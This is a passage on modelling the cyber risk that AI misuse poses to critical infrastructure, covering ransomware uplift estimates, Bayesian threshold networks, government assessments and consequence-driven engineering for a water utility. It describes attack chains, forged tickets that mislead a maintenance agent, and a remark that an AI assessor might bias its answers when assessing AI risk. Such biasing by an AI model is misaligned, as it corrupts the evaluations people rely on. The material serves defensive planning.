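In the utility's lockout scenario, one serious attempt every five years and a 1% chance of success give 0.002 loss events a year (0.2 × 0.01). Each event would mean a million person-hours without water, so the expected loss is 2,000 person-hours a year. Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing a risk to a single product of this kind, and FAIR partly meets the objection by using ranges. Instead of 1%, the assessor might enter "0.2% to 5%, most likely 1%". A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

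FAIR was built for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. It has no means of tracing how a particular AI ability makes a particular attack easier. In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method meant to fill that gap. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate harm like this:

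Annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The formula has four factors because AI could change any of them. It might bring in new criminals, let existing ones attack more often, make attacks more likely to succeed, or increase the damage each attack does.

### Why small gains multiply

Most attacks require the attacker to complete every step in a chain. With six steps and a 50% chance at each, an attack succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 11.8% of the time (0.7⁶), more than seven times as often. Raising the chance at only one step to 70% would give a success rate of 2.2%. A modest improvement in general ability can therefore raise the success rate more than a large improvement in one skill.

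The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of success *given success in all the steps before*:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50%, so an assessor who multiplied this average across six steps would again get 1.6%. But the first step stops most of the unskilled attackers. Nine-tenths of those who reach the second step are skilled, so the average success rate there is 82%. It rises to 89% at the third step and is about 90% from then on. The true success rate for all six steps is 26.6%, or 17 times the assessor's figure.

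An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and count a step twice. If 50 attackers in 100 get into the utility's office network and 45 of them go on to reach the pump controllers, the success rate for the second step is 90%. A specialist asked only "how many attackers reach the controllers?" would answer 45%. Multiplying that by the 50% for the first step gives 22.5%, half the true rate. Murray and colleagues avoid this by asking experts to assume that the attacker has completed the previous step, which implies success in all the earlier ones.

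### A baseline without AI

The SaferAI-led method has six steps. Murray and colleagues choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate those factors for a world without useful AI, pick indicators of AI ability, ask experts how the factors would change as AI improves, and run a simulation.

The team defined scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack, and kept nine. These range from an amateur redirecting invoices to a state stealing weapons designs, and two involve sabotage of electricity companies. The team dropped combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That exclusion looks less safe after the intrusion in Monterrey, because the attacker there had shown little understanding of control systems.

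The scenario they published in full is a ransomware attack. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, leaving out any whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. Scouting and preparation count as certain. The baseline estimates for the rest are:

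| Step | Chance, given success so far | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Find the important systems | 85% | 17.9% |
| Spread to them | 65% | 11.6% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 10.4% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 6.4% |

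Every step has at least an even chance of success, yet only about one attempt in 16 succeeds overall. The table also shows where AI could help an attacker most. Raising the chance of success at "run malicious code" to 90% would multiply the overall chance by 1.8, while making "gather the data" certain would multiply it by only 1.1. A defender has more choice of where to act, because halving the chance of success at any step halves the overall chance.

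The team estimated the number of groups through a series of assumptions. It started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who rent the software from its makers, and assumed that 200 of them were groups of about ten people. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves nine groups, which the team rounded to ten. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per group a year, and the team settled on 200. Each successful attack causes about $0.8 million in damage, which includes recovery costs and an average ransom that allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay.

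10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the team scaled the ransoms up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports only the total, since twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same answer. The separate estimates of attempts and success look doubtful, because the team's records of past attacks suggested that a ten-person group succeeds 30 to 40 times a year, whereas the model implies about 13.

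### Estimates from people and from a language model

To connect the baseline to AI, Murray and colleagues used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. They ordered the tasks by difficulty and tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks. An expert would estimate, for example, the chance that attackers would break in if they had an AI that could solve a certain BountyBench task and every easier one.

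Some of these links are weak. The team tied ransom negotiation to Cybench because Cybench's puzzles include cryptography, but acknowledged that neither benchmark suits the task. Models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To fit this result into the scheme, the team treated o3 as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of them.

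No records show how a benchmark score changes the number of ransomware gangs, so the estimates had to come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from specialists. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. Stating confidence separately is useful because two people can both answer "50% to 70%" when one is nearly certain and the other is not. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks for each, one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from every expert.

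The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Not all the answers were careful. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The width of the stated ranges also didn't consistently reflect the experts' uncertainty. Some experts gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, while others hardly adjusted their ranges.

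The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario so it could compare their estimates with the human ones. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

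That gap grows when the factors are multiplied. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 2.7% of what it should be (0.3³). The actual difference was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could still be ten times the simulated experts' estimate or more. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, contrary to their instructions.

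### What the simulation found

Multiplying best guesses hides how uncertain they are. The harm in the ransomware baseline would be about $29,000 a year if every factor took its low value and about $16 billion if every factor took its high value. Neither extreme is realistic, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their limits at once. Murray and colleagues therefore drew 100,000 random combinations of values. With the AI of October 2025, as judged by the simulated experts, 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. With an AI that could solve the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks, that range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

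The most common result with the October 2025 models was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline of $102 million. This doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the simulated results have a long upper tail that pulls their average far above the most common value. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead.

On that comparison, AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. No single factor accounted for the increases. Because the factors multiply, the team measured each one's share on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the number of actors doubles and the chance of success quadruples, harm rises eightfold, and the chance of success accounts for two-thirds of the increase because quadrupling is two of the three doublings. The number of attempts per actor was not the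 largest contributor in any scenario.

The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall was probably an artefact of how the team calculated averages. Suppose the baseline number of groups ranges from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10. The team's formula, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the average drops to 10, and the risk falls by about a quarter even though the expected behaviour of attackers hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues found the same narrowing in the two exceptions and in some factors of other scenarios, so it could have distorted those results too.

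In both infrastructure scenarios, leading state hacking units cross from an electricity company's office network into its control systems and open breakers. Tens of thousands of people lose power when the company has about 500,000 customers, and about a million do when it has 7 to 9 million. The estimated risk rose in both scenarios, but the estimates came from simulated experts rather than a human panel. For the larger company, the simulated experts consistently argued that AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits.

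That argument is out of date. In the study, "current AI" meant o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The estimates for an AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks are probably the better guide now, though the experts had to imagine such a system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Murray co-wrote in 2026, briefly summarises the study but contains no new estimates.

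The model also leaves out much that an infrastructure operator would want to know. It measures harm only in dollars, so a death at the dialysis clinic or hours without water would affect the result only through their financial cost. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new measures. It includes only one route to the target. If an attacker had two independent routes, each with a 6.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 12.4% (0.064 + 0.064 − 0.064²).

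Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as ranking which risks to deal with first.

### A network for judging thresholds

An AI developer or regulator may instead need to know whether the risk has become intolerable. Developers often define capability thresholds with words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and they treat a model as safe until it crosses one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a threshold has been crossed, and illustrates the idea with phishing.

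A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables influence which. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The SaferAI-led team also uses a Bayesian network, to calculate a dollar figure. In Jackson and colleagues' version, the final node might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, and the network includes both defences and AI capabilities.

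A very small network could concern the risk that AI-assisted attacks pose to a country's water supply. With invented numbers, the table for its final node might be:

| Can AI take over pump controllers unaided? | Are most controllers reachable from the internet? | Chance that the risk is intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 5% |
| No | No | 1% |

Suppose analysts put the chance that AI has this ability at 20%, and the chance that most controllers are reachable at 50%. The overall chance that the risk is intolerable is then

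0.2 × (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 9.4%

Now a new model passes a test on a cyber range. If a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 10% of the time by exploiting a loophole, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the ability exists:

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

After the test, the chance that the risk is intolerable rises from 9.4% to 25%. If utilities then took nearly all their controllers off the internet, the chance would fall to 7%, lower than before the test. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If they learned that the risk was intolerable before anyone had run the test, there would be a 74% chance that AI had the ability. This helps them decide what to investigate first.

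Similar networks have helped with other rare events, such as ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants, where experts had to fill many of the gaps in the records. Researchers have also combined one with FAIR. But a realistic network for AI would be much harder to build than the example. A node with two yes-or-no influences needs a table with four rows. With ten such influences it needs 1,024 rows, and if each of the ten has four states, it needs more than a million. Experts can't fill in tables of that size, so analysts have to leave out influences or assume simple rules for combining them.

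The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a loop. In practice, though, attacks on controllers lead utilities to disconnect them, which leads attackers to try stolen logins, which leads utilities to change their defences again. Analysts can represent this cycle by making a separate copy of each variable for each month, so that January's attacks influence February's defences. Five variables then become 60 over a year, and each needs its own probabilities.

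Even with a perfect network, people would still have to decide what "intolerable" risk means and whether a 25% chance of it justifies halting a model's release. Jackson and colleagues treat the definition as a decision for society. They add that the people who control these risks are usually not the ones who bear them, so public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards. The network also needs staff to keep it up to date, and some of its evidence will come from security companies that profit when a threat looks serious.

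### Models that nobody can fully check

Analysts can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for AI-assisted catastrophes, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of modeling these events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a workshop of 22 experts at which this was one of the hardest problems, and the participants did not solve it.

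They suggested testing parts of a probability model instead. Researchers could give novices a hacking task, some with an AI model and some without, and check the difference in their success against the probability model's figure for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the output changes. If doubling an uncertain figure hardly affects the total, an error in that figure matters little. These checks can reveal a badly built model, but a model that passes them can still misestimate the real risk.

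Another difficulty is that inputs can be correlated. An AI that writes better malware is probably also better at avoiding detection, yet most current models treat such factors as independent. In the six-step attack, for example, AI might be equally likely to have left each step's success rate at 50% or raised it to 70%. If all six rates have risen, the attack succeeds 11.8% of the time. The chance that all six have risen is one in 64 if the steps are independent, but one in two if a single underlying ability drives them all. The average success rate of the attack changes much less, from 4.7% to 6.7%. Ignoring the correlation therefore distorts estimates of bad outcomes more than estimates of the average.

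Describing every connection between factors isn't practical either. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and each pair would need its own estimate. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by taking all the estimates in a simulated run from the same expert, so that the view of someone who expects AI to help everywhere carries through the whole run. This doesn't capture the doubts of an expert who is unsure about every step for the same reason.

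Analysts are also losing the baseline they need to measure uplift, which is how well attackers do without AI. The SaferAI-led team used statistics from before criminals had widely adopted AI. As attackers build it into routine work, there will be fewer AI-free attacks to observe, and incident records often don't mention whether the attacker used AI. Analysts may have to rely on experiments with volunteers, which can't reproduce what a state's best hackers can do. This matters more to AI developers, who have to know what their models add, than to operators like the water utility, which has to prepare for every attack whatever tools the attacker used.

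A new kind of attack has no baseline to multiply. If no amateurs attack pumping stations today, the number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst has to estimate the new number of actors directly.

Using AI to produce the estimates makes the method partly circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied the simulated experts' judgements and was one of the models being judged. The workshop paper warns that more capable systems might recognise when they are helping to assess AI risk, which could bias their answers. But human experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce and expensive. The participants were interested in testing combinations of human and simulated experts, and in using people with a record of accurate forecasting, though it isn't known whether general forecasting skill carries over to technical questions like these.

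The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, because no single model is trustworthy. One model might put the annual damage at $50 million and another at $1 billion, but if the same safeguard removes the most risk in both, a decision-maker can act on that result. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share data or simulated experts, since a single error could then skew them all.

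### Disagreement and false precision

The case for publishing numbers despite all this is that they make disagreements specific. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong, but a predicted tenfold increase can be compared with later losses. They cite aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can design to that figure, and inspectors can challenge the calculation.

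Experts in the ransomware study disagreed about how many new gangs AI would create. Some thought that people would reuse old ransomware code and start on their own. Others replied that the main barrier isn't technical, citing the one-bitcoin deposit that LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had demanded from each affiliate. Investigators could look into what the main barrier is. If everyone had rated the risk "high", the disagreement might never have come up.

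Numerical estimates are harder to prove wrong in practice than in principle. The top of the range for ransomware with October 2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom, so actual losses could rise tenfold and still fit the model. The range also describes uncertainty about the *average* year, and any particular year may be much better or worse.

The charge of false precision also has some force. The study's table of results gives the top of that range to a hundredth of a cent, as $1,748,881,431.3670, although one of the inputs was a judgement that fell between 150 and 400. Participants in the workshop worried that adding detail to a model when the data are poor gives "a false sense of accuracy". Rounding would remove the spurious digits, but a manager who remembers only "$102 million" will still think the estimate is more certain than it is. A label such as "high" is just as uncertain, however,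 and makes the uncertainty harder to see. It is better to publish the range and the assumptions with the number.

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of how often attacks occur. Suppose that taking the water utility's controllers off the internet would cut the chance of a successful lockout by 90%, while a faster switch to manual operation would cut the harm from each lockout by 80%. Disconnecting the controllers prevents more expected harm whether there are two attempts a year or one every five years, because the harm each option prevents is proportional to the number of attempts. The utility only needs to compare the two percentages, which it can test on its own equipment.

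That advantage disappears when the utility compares an attack with an ordinary fault. In the utility's list, the low forecast (a fault) and the lockout (an attack) each have an expected loss of 2,000 person-hours a year, but the lockout's figure would be 200,000 if there were two attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. Managers dividing a budget between the two need to see that whole range and ask what evidence would narrow it.

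## How governments assess whole sectors

The water utility's managers can inspect everything on their own list of risks. A government that wants to know how AI affects the risk of losing water, power or payments has to assess thousands of operators it doesn't run, and it relies on them to report what AI they use.

### Six activities for judging an assessment

An executive order of October 2023 required the nine US agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They produced 17 assessments, one for each of the country's 16 sectors and one for election systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked all 17 against six activities it drew from federal guidance and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

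| Activity | Finding for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| 1. Document the method, including sources and assumptions | 15 did so fully, 2 partly |
| 2. Identify uses of AI in the sector | All 17 did so fully |
| 3. Identify potential risks: threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
| 4. Evaluate the level of risk, from likelihood and impact together | None did so fully |
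| 5. Identify remedies | 16 did so fully, 1 not at all |
| 6. Match the remedies to the risks | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment stated how likely anything was. GAO gave full credit only to assessments that covered threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact, and this one did not receive it, so it must have left out at least one of the other three. Some assessments gave very little detail when they tried to match remedies to risks. One mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without identifying them.

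On the water utility's list, the lockout would do 100 times as much harm as the low forecast, although the two have the same expected loss. An agency that knows only the impact of each event will tend to spend its money on the rarest ones.

GAO's checklist is useful for any assessment, including a single company's, but it covers only whether each part is present, so a wild guess at a likelihood could get the same credit as a careful estimate. None of the six activities explicitly requires assessors to check whether several risks share a cause. A water-sector assessment could therefore complete all six and still miss the shared risk from a forecasting model that 100 utilities rent. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors, so a utility can't find out how well its own sector was assessed.

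### Why the likelihoods were missing

The agencies had 90 days, which they called a significant challenge. Most also said that they had little data on the uses or risks of AI, and that its uses were changing quickly. CISA officials thought the shortage of historical data might continue.

The shortage of data explains why nobody could count past events, but it doesn't fully explain why 16 assessments gave no likelihood, because an analyst with little data can still state a wide range. A simpler explanation is that nobody had asked for a likelihood. Most agencies followed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) template that left out likelihood, the level of risk and which remedies addressed which risks, the three gaps GAO found most often.

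CISA issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to match remedies to particular uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. The template still didn't fully cover likelihood, and GAO recommended that DHS close the remaining gaps quickly. DHS agreed and expected to finish by March 31, 2025.

President Trump revoked the original executive order in January 2025. In March, another order paused the 2024 memorandum that sets out the agencies' infrastructure duties, pending a review of the whole policy. DHS told GAO that nobody can develop new sector assessments until that review ends. The recommendation was still open in July 2026, and the expected completion date had moved to March 31, 2027, two years later than DHS first planned. The assessments that GAO audited date from January 2024. It was more than two years before any AI model completed even the British government's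 simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

### Britain's forecasts in numbers

Britain's NCSC does attach probabilities to its forecasts. NCSC analysts choose their words from a yardstick that British intelligence assessors share:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
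| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The bands don't touch, so an analyst who has 77% in mind must round it one way or the other.

In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. It gave the same rating to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in their cyber operations by then. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes the ransomware forecast from an earlier one, which ministers passed on to Parliament in July. The earlier forecast was that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI against known weaknesses in infrastructure's older technology by 2028.

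Some of these statements are less reassuring when read against the yardstick. The NCSC considers AI "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. If it uses the word in its formal sense, that means a 25–35% chance that AI will do so. This matters to the water utility, whose low figure for a lockout depends partly on few attackers wanting to cause one. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, by contrast, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without a probability word. Many people will read only the headline and take a forecast of 80–90% as a certainty.

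A national forecast also says much less about a single operator than it seems to. Take the middle of the band, 85%, as the chance of at least one such attack. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, the expected number over the period is

−ln(1 − 0.85) = 1.9

If this risk were spread evenly over 1,000 operators, an invented number, each would have a 0.19% chance of an attack. Across the full 80% to 90% band, that chance ranges from 0.16% to 0.23%. A utility that moved ransomware to the top row of its risk matrix because the NCSC had called an attack "highly likely" would overstate its own risk several hundredfold. An operator with old, reachable equipment would have a risk well above the average.

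The implied attack rate also depends on how the deadline is read. Counting from November 2026, "by 2028" could mean 14 months, to the start of 2028, or 26 months, to the end of it. The same 85% implies about 1.6 attacks a year over 14 months, or 0.9 over 26.

The National Risk Register puts the likelihood of a cyber attack on water infrastructure at 5–25% over two years. This is consistent with the NCSC's forecast, but the two figures aren't interchangeable. The register rates a reasonable worst case in one sector, whereas a single ransomware attack on any part of the country's infrastructure would fulfil the NCSC's forecast, even if it did little harm.

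Between September 2025 and August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026 affected critical infrastructure or the organisations that support it. Constantin cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion a year. That figure covers every sector and every kind of attack, so multiplying it by the "highly likely" forecast would not give the expected harm from AI-powered ransomware.

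The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that its analysts combine open sources with classified intelligence, so outsiders can't retrace their reasoning. Outsiders can still check the forecasts over time, since 16 to 18 of every 20 that the NCSC rates "highly likely" should come true. One failed forecast would prove very little, and people may disagree about whether a forecast came true, for example if it depends on whether a given piece of malware was AI-powered.

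Looking for weaknesses directly may give better evidence. Martin reports that the NCSC will spend £70 million on a centre that uses AI to identify vulnerabilities across British infrastructure and the wider economy. A pilot on government networks found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Officials could use counts like these to learn how many utilities have controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, an input to the risk that the government can measure before an attack.

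### Australia's counts and labels

Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) publishes an annual review of risks to infrastructure. Its *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025) includes chapters on setting priorities and on how sectors depend on one another, then covers five groups of hazards: cyber, supply chain, physical, natural and personnel.

*Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier", where the government had previously called it an emerging technology risk. According to the review, AI gives attackers with few skills access to techniques that used to require specialist knowledge, and can generate new variants of malware faster than traditional detection can handle, but the review gives no rate. A planner would want to know the size of the multiplier. A multiplier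 of 1.2 would raise the water utility's chance of a lockout from 0.2% to 0.24%, and the managers could leave their budget alone, whereas a multiplier of 20 would raise it to 4%.

Australia's numbers come from a different agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) gives its figures for the year to June 2026:

| Incidents | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
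|---|---|---|
| All that the agency responded to | 1,253 | 1,524 |
| Aimed at federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 |
| Aimed at national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 |

A minister could cite the first two rows as evidence that the threat was growing, or the third as evidence that it was shrinking. The counts also depend on which incidents the agency hears about and chooses to help with.

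None of the 1,524 incidents cut off an essential system, but a single year of data is weak evidence about rare events.

Operators do much of the work. CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* sets out the risks of AI and operators' duties under a 2018 law, and CISC's *Risk Advisory for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) advises them on assessing their own risks. Gliddon (2026) reports in *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* that new rules will take effect in 2027, with extended grace periods. The rules will require water, electricity, gas and other operators to identify risks, including their use of AI, and to reduce or eliminate them. Mills says that a framework from October 2026 also obliges operators to report AI threats. If operators all used the same definitions, their reports could eventually supply some of the historical data that the American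 agencies lacked.

| | What it puts in numbers | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US sector assessments, 2024 | Uses of AI (more than 150 beneficial ones) | Likelihood in all but one, and the level of risk |
| UK, NCSC, 2026 | Past incidents; a probability band for each forecast | How many attacks to expect and how much harm they would do |
| Australia, 2026 | Past incidents | How much AI adds to each risk |

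In November 2026 the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, working with the security company Fortinet, reported that Australia had no national measure of how well its infrastructure withstands disruption. It recommended recording how long outages last, how long recovery takes and how often failures cascade, according to Xinhua's *Australia lacks national measure of critical infrastructure resilience* (2026). Fortinet sells protection against the threats the report describes, but these measurements don't depend on anyone's judgement about attackers, and an operator can do a good deal of planning with them alone.

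### Starting from the worst tolerable loss

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, developed a method that doesn't need a likelihood. Its name is Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, and Bochman and Freeman set it out in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021). The method starts from the assumption that a skilled and patient attacker who picks a target will get in. The question is then what the attacker could do once inside, and how to make the worst of it physically impossible or at least survivable. There are four phases:

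1. Consequence prioritisation. Managers and engineers list the events that the organisation could not accept, and score them by harm.
2. System-of-systems analysis. The team gathers everything that bears on those events, from wiring diagrams and controller programs to suppliers' contracts and maintenance routines.
3. Consequence-based targeting. The team plans the attack as an adversary would, working out what access and information each route requires.
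4. Mitigations and protections. Engineers block the routes or limit the damage, preferably with changes that an attacker can't undo over a network.

For the water utility, the first phase might produce the table below. Each event gets a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of four criteria. The scale and the scores are invented, but area, duration, safety and cost are also among the laboratory's criteria.

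| Event | Area | Duration | Safety | Cost | Plain total | Total with safety tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps wrecked across the city, several days without water | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| The hilltop district's only pump out of action for two days | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Controllers locked for five hours | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Billing system down for a week | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 13 |

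The unweighted total ranks the billing system above the hilltop pump, although the pump's district has a dialysis clinic and a late bill endangers no one's life. Tripling the weight for safety reverses the order. The method still does arithmetic with ranks, so it has the same problem that makes risk matrices unreliable. But the utility's managers now have to judge how much a life matters compared with a bill, which they can debate, instead of estimating how many criminals will try to break in next year, which they have no way of knowing.

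Suppose the assessors take the hilltop pump into the second phase. They now trace the dependency map backwards, from the pump to everything that can stop it. The controller can stop it, and so can anyone with a supervisor's login. The maintenance agent can order the pump out of service, and anyone with a web browser can send the agent a ticket. The demand forecast can leave the pump off too long but can't damage it.

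In the third phase, the team looks for ways an attacker could keep the pump out of action for two days, and finds two. An attacker with a stolen login could switch the pump on and off until the motor overheats and burns out. An attacker could also forge a series of tickets that report a failing bearing convincingly enough for the agent to order a full overhaul, and a crew would take the pump apart. The team rules out a third route, false weather data, because it would spoil the forecast and empty the reservoir, but the operators could refill it as soon as they noticed.

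The fourth phase compares possible safeguards against the two routes.

| Safeguard | Motor burnt out with a stolen login | Pump dismantled after forged tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch in the reservoir | No help | No help |
| Timer relay with no network connection, which limits restarts | Prevents it | No help |
| An engineer inspects the pump before anyone dismantles it | No help | Probably prevents it |
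| Contract for a portable pump | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage |
| Standby pump with separate controls | Keeps the water on | Keeps the water on |

The timer relay costs little and works however clever the attacker's AI is, because no command can reach it.

Working back from a tolerable loss also gives the utility a target it can test. If *N* people depend on a pump, the reservoir lasts *B* hours without it and the repair takes *T* hours, the harm in person-hours is *N* × (*T* − *B*), or zero if the repair finishes first. To keep the harm below a limit *L*, the utility needs

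T ≤ B + L ÷ N

If the hilltop reservoir lasts six hours and the managers accept at most 20,000 person-hours without water, the utility must restore pumping within 6 + 20,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10 hours. A two-day repair would leave 5,000 people without water for 42 hours, which is 210,000 person-hours and more than ten times the limit. A portable pump would meet the limit if it arrived and started within ten hours. The clinic can't accept any interruption, so it needs its own tank or an agreement with another clinic.

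None of these steps required an estimate of how often attackers will try. The plan also covers an ordinary breakdown that disables the same pump.

For a whole sector, the calculation has to include resources that operators share. Each of 100 utilities might have a contract for a portable pump and pass the ten-hour test in a drill. But if the same agent makes the same mistake at all of them in one week, and the contractors own 12 pumps in total, 88 of those plans will fail. Only someone looking at all the utilities together, usually a regulator, can discover this beforehand.

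### Ranking AI by the functions it supports

Idaho's method suits a single plant or company. A government assessing AI across 16 sectors needs a quicker way to decide where to look first. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE list, proposed one in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023). It would give the highest priority to uses of AI whose disruption would disrupt one of the 55 National Critical Functions, a list of services such as supplying water and generating electricity that CISA published in 2019.

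At the water utility, this would separate the demand forecast and the maintenance agent, which both support the water supply, from a chatbot that answers questions about bills. It would also shift attention from individual operators to their suppliers. The utility serves 200,000 people, or about 0.06% of Americans, so its forecast would rank low. If 100 utilities of that size rent the same model, its failure would affect 20 million people, about 6% of the country, and the model would rank high even though none of the forecasting firm's customers would rank high individually.

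A ranking like this depends on accurate information, and the forecasting firm may be the only organisation that knows who its customers are. The ranking also needs to account for how long each function would continue without the AI. A model that supports the water supply of 20 million people is much less worrying if all its customers can schedule the pumps by hand. Somebody still has to judge whether losing water for a day is worse than losing payments for a week, because the list of functions doesn't include that comparison.

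### Official advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Under its four principles, operators should understand what AI can and can't do and train their staff accordingly, consider whether a particular use of AI in these systems is worth the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

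Much of the advice limits consequences without estimating likelihoods. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions in OT. They prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI permanent access to that network. They also tell operators to ask suppliers which products contain AI and whether customers can switch it off.

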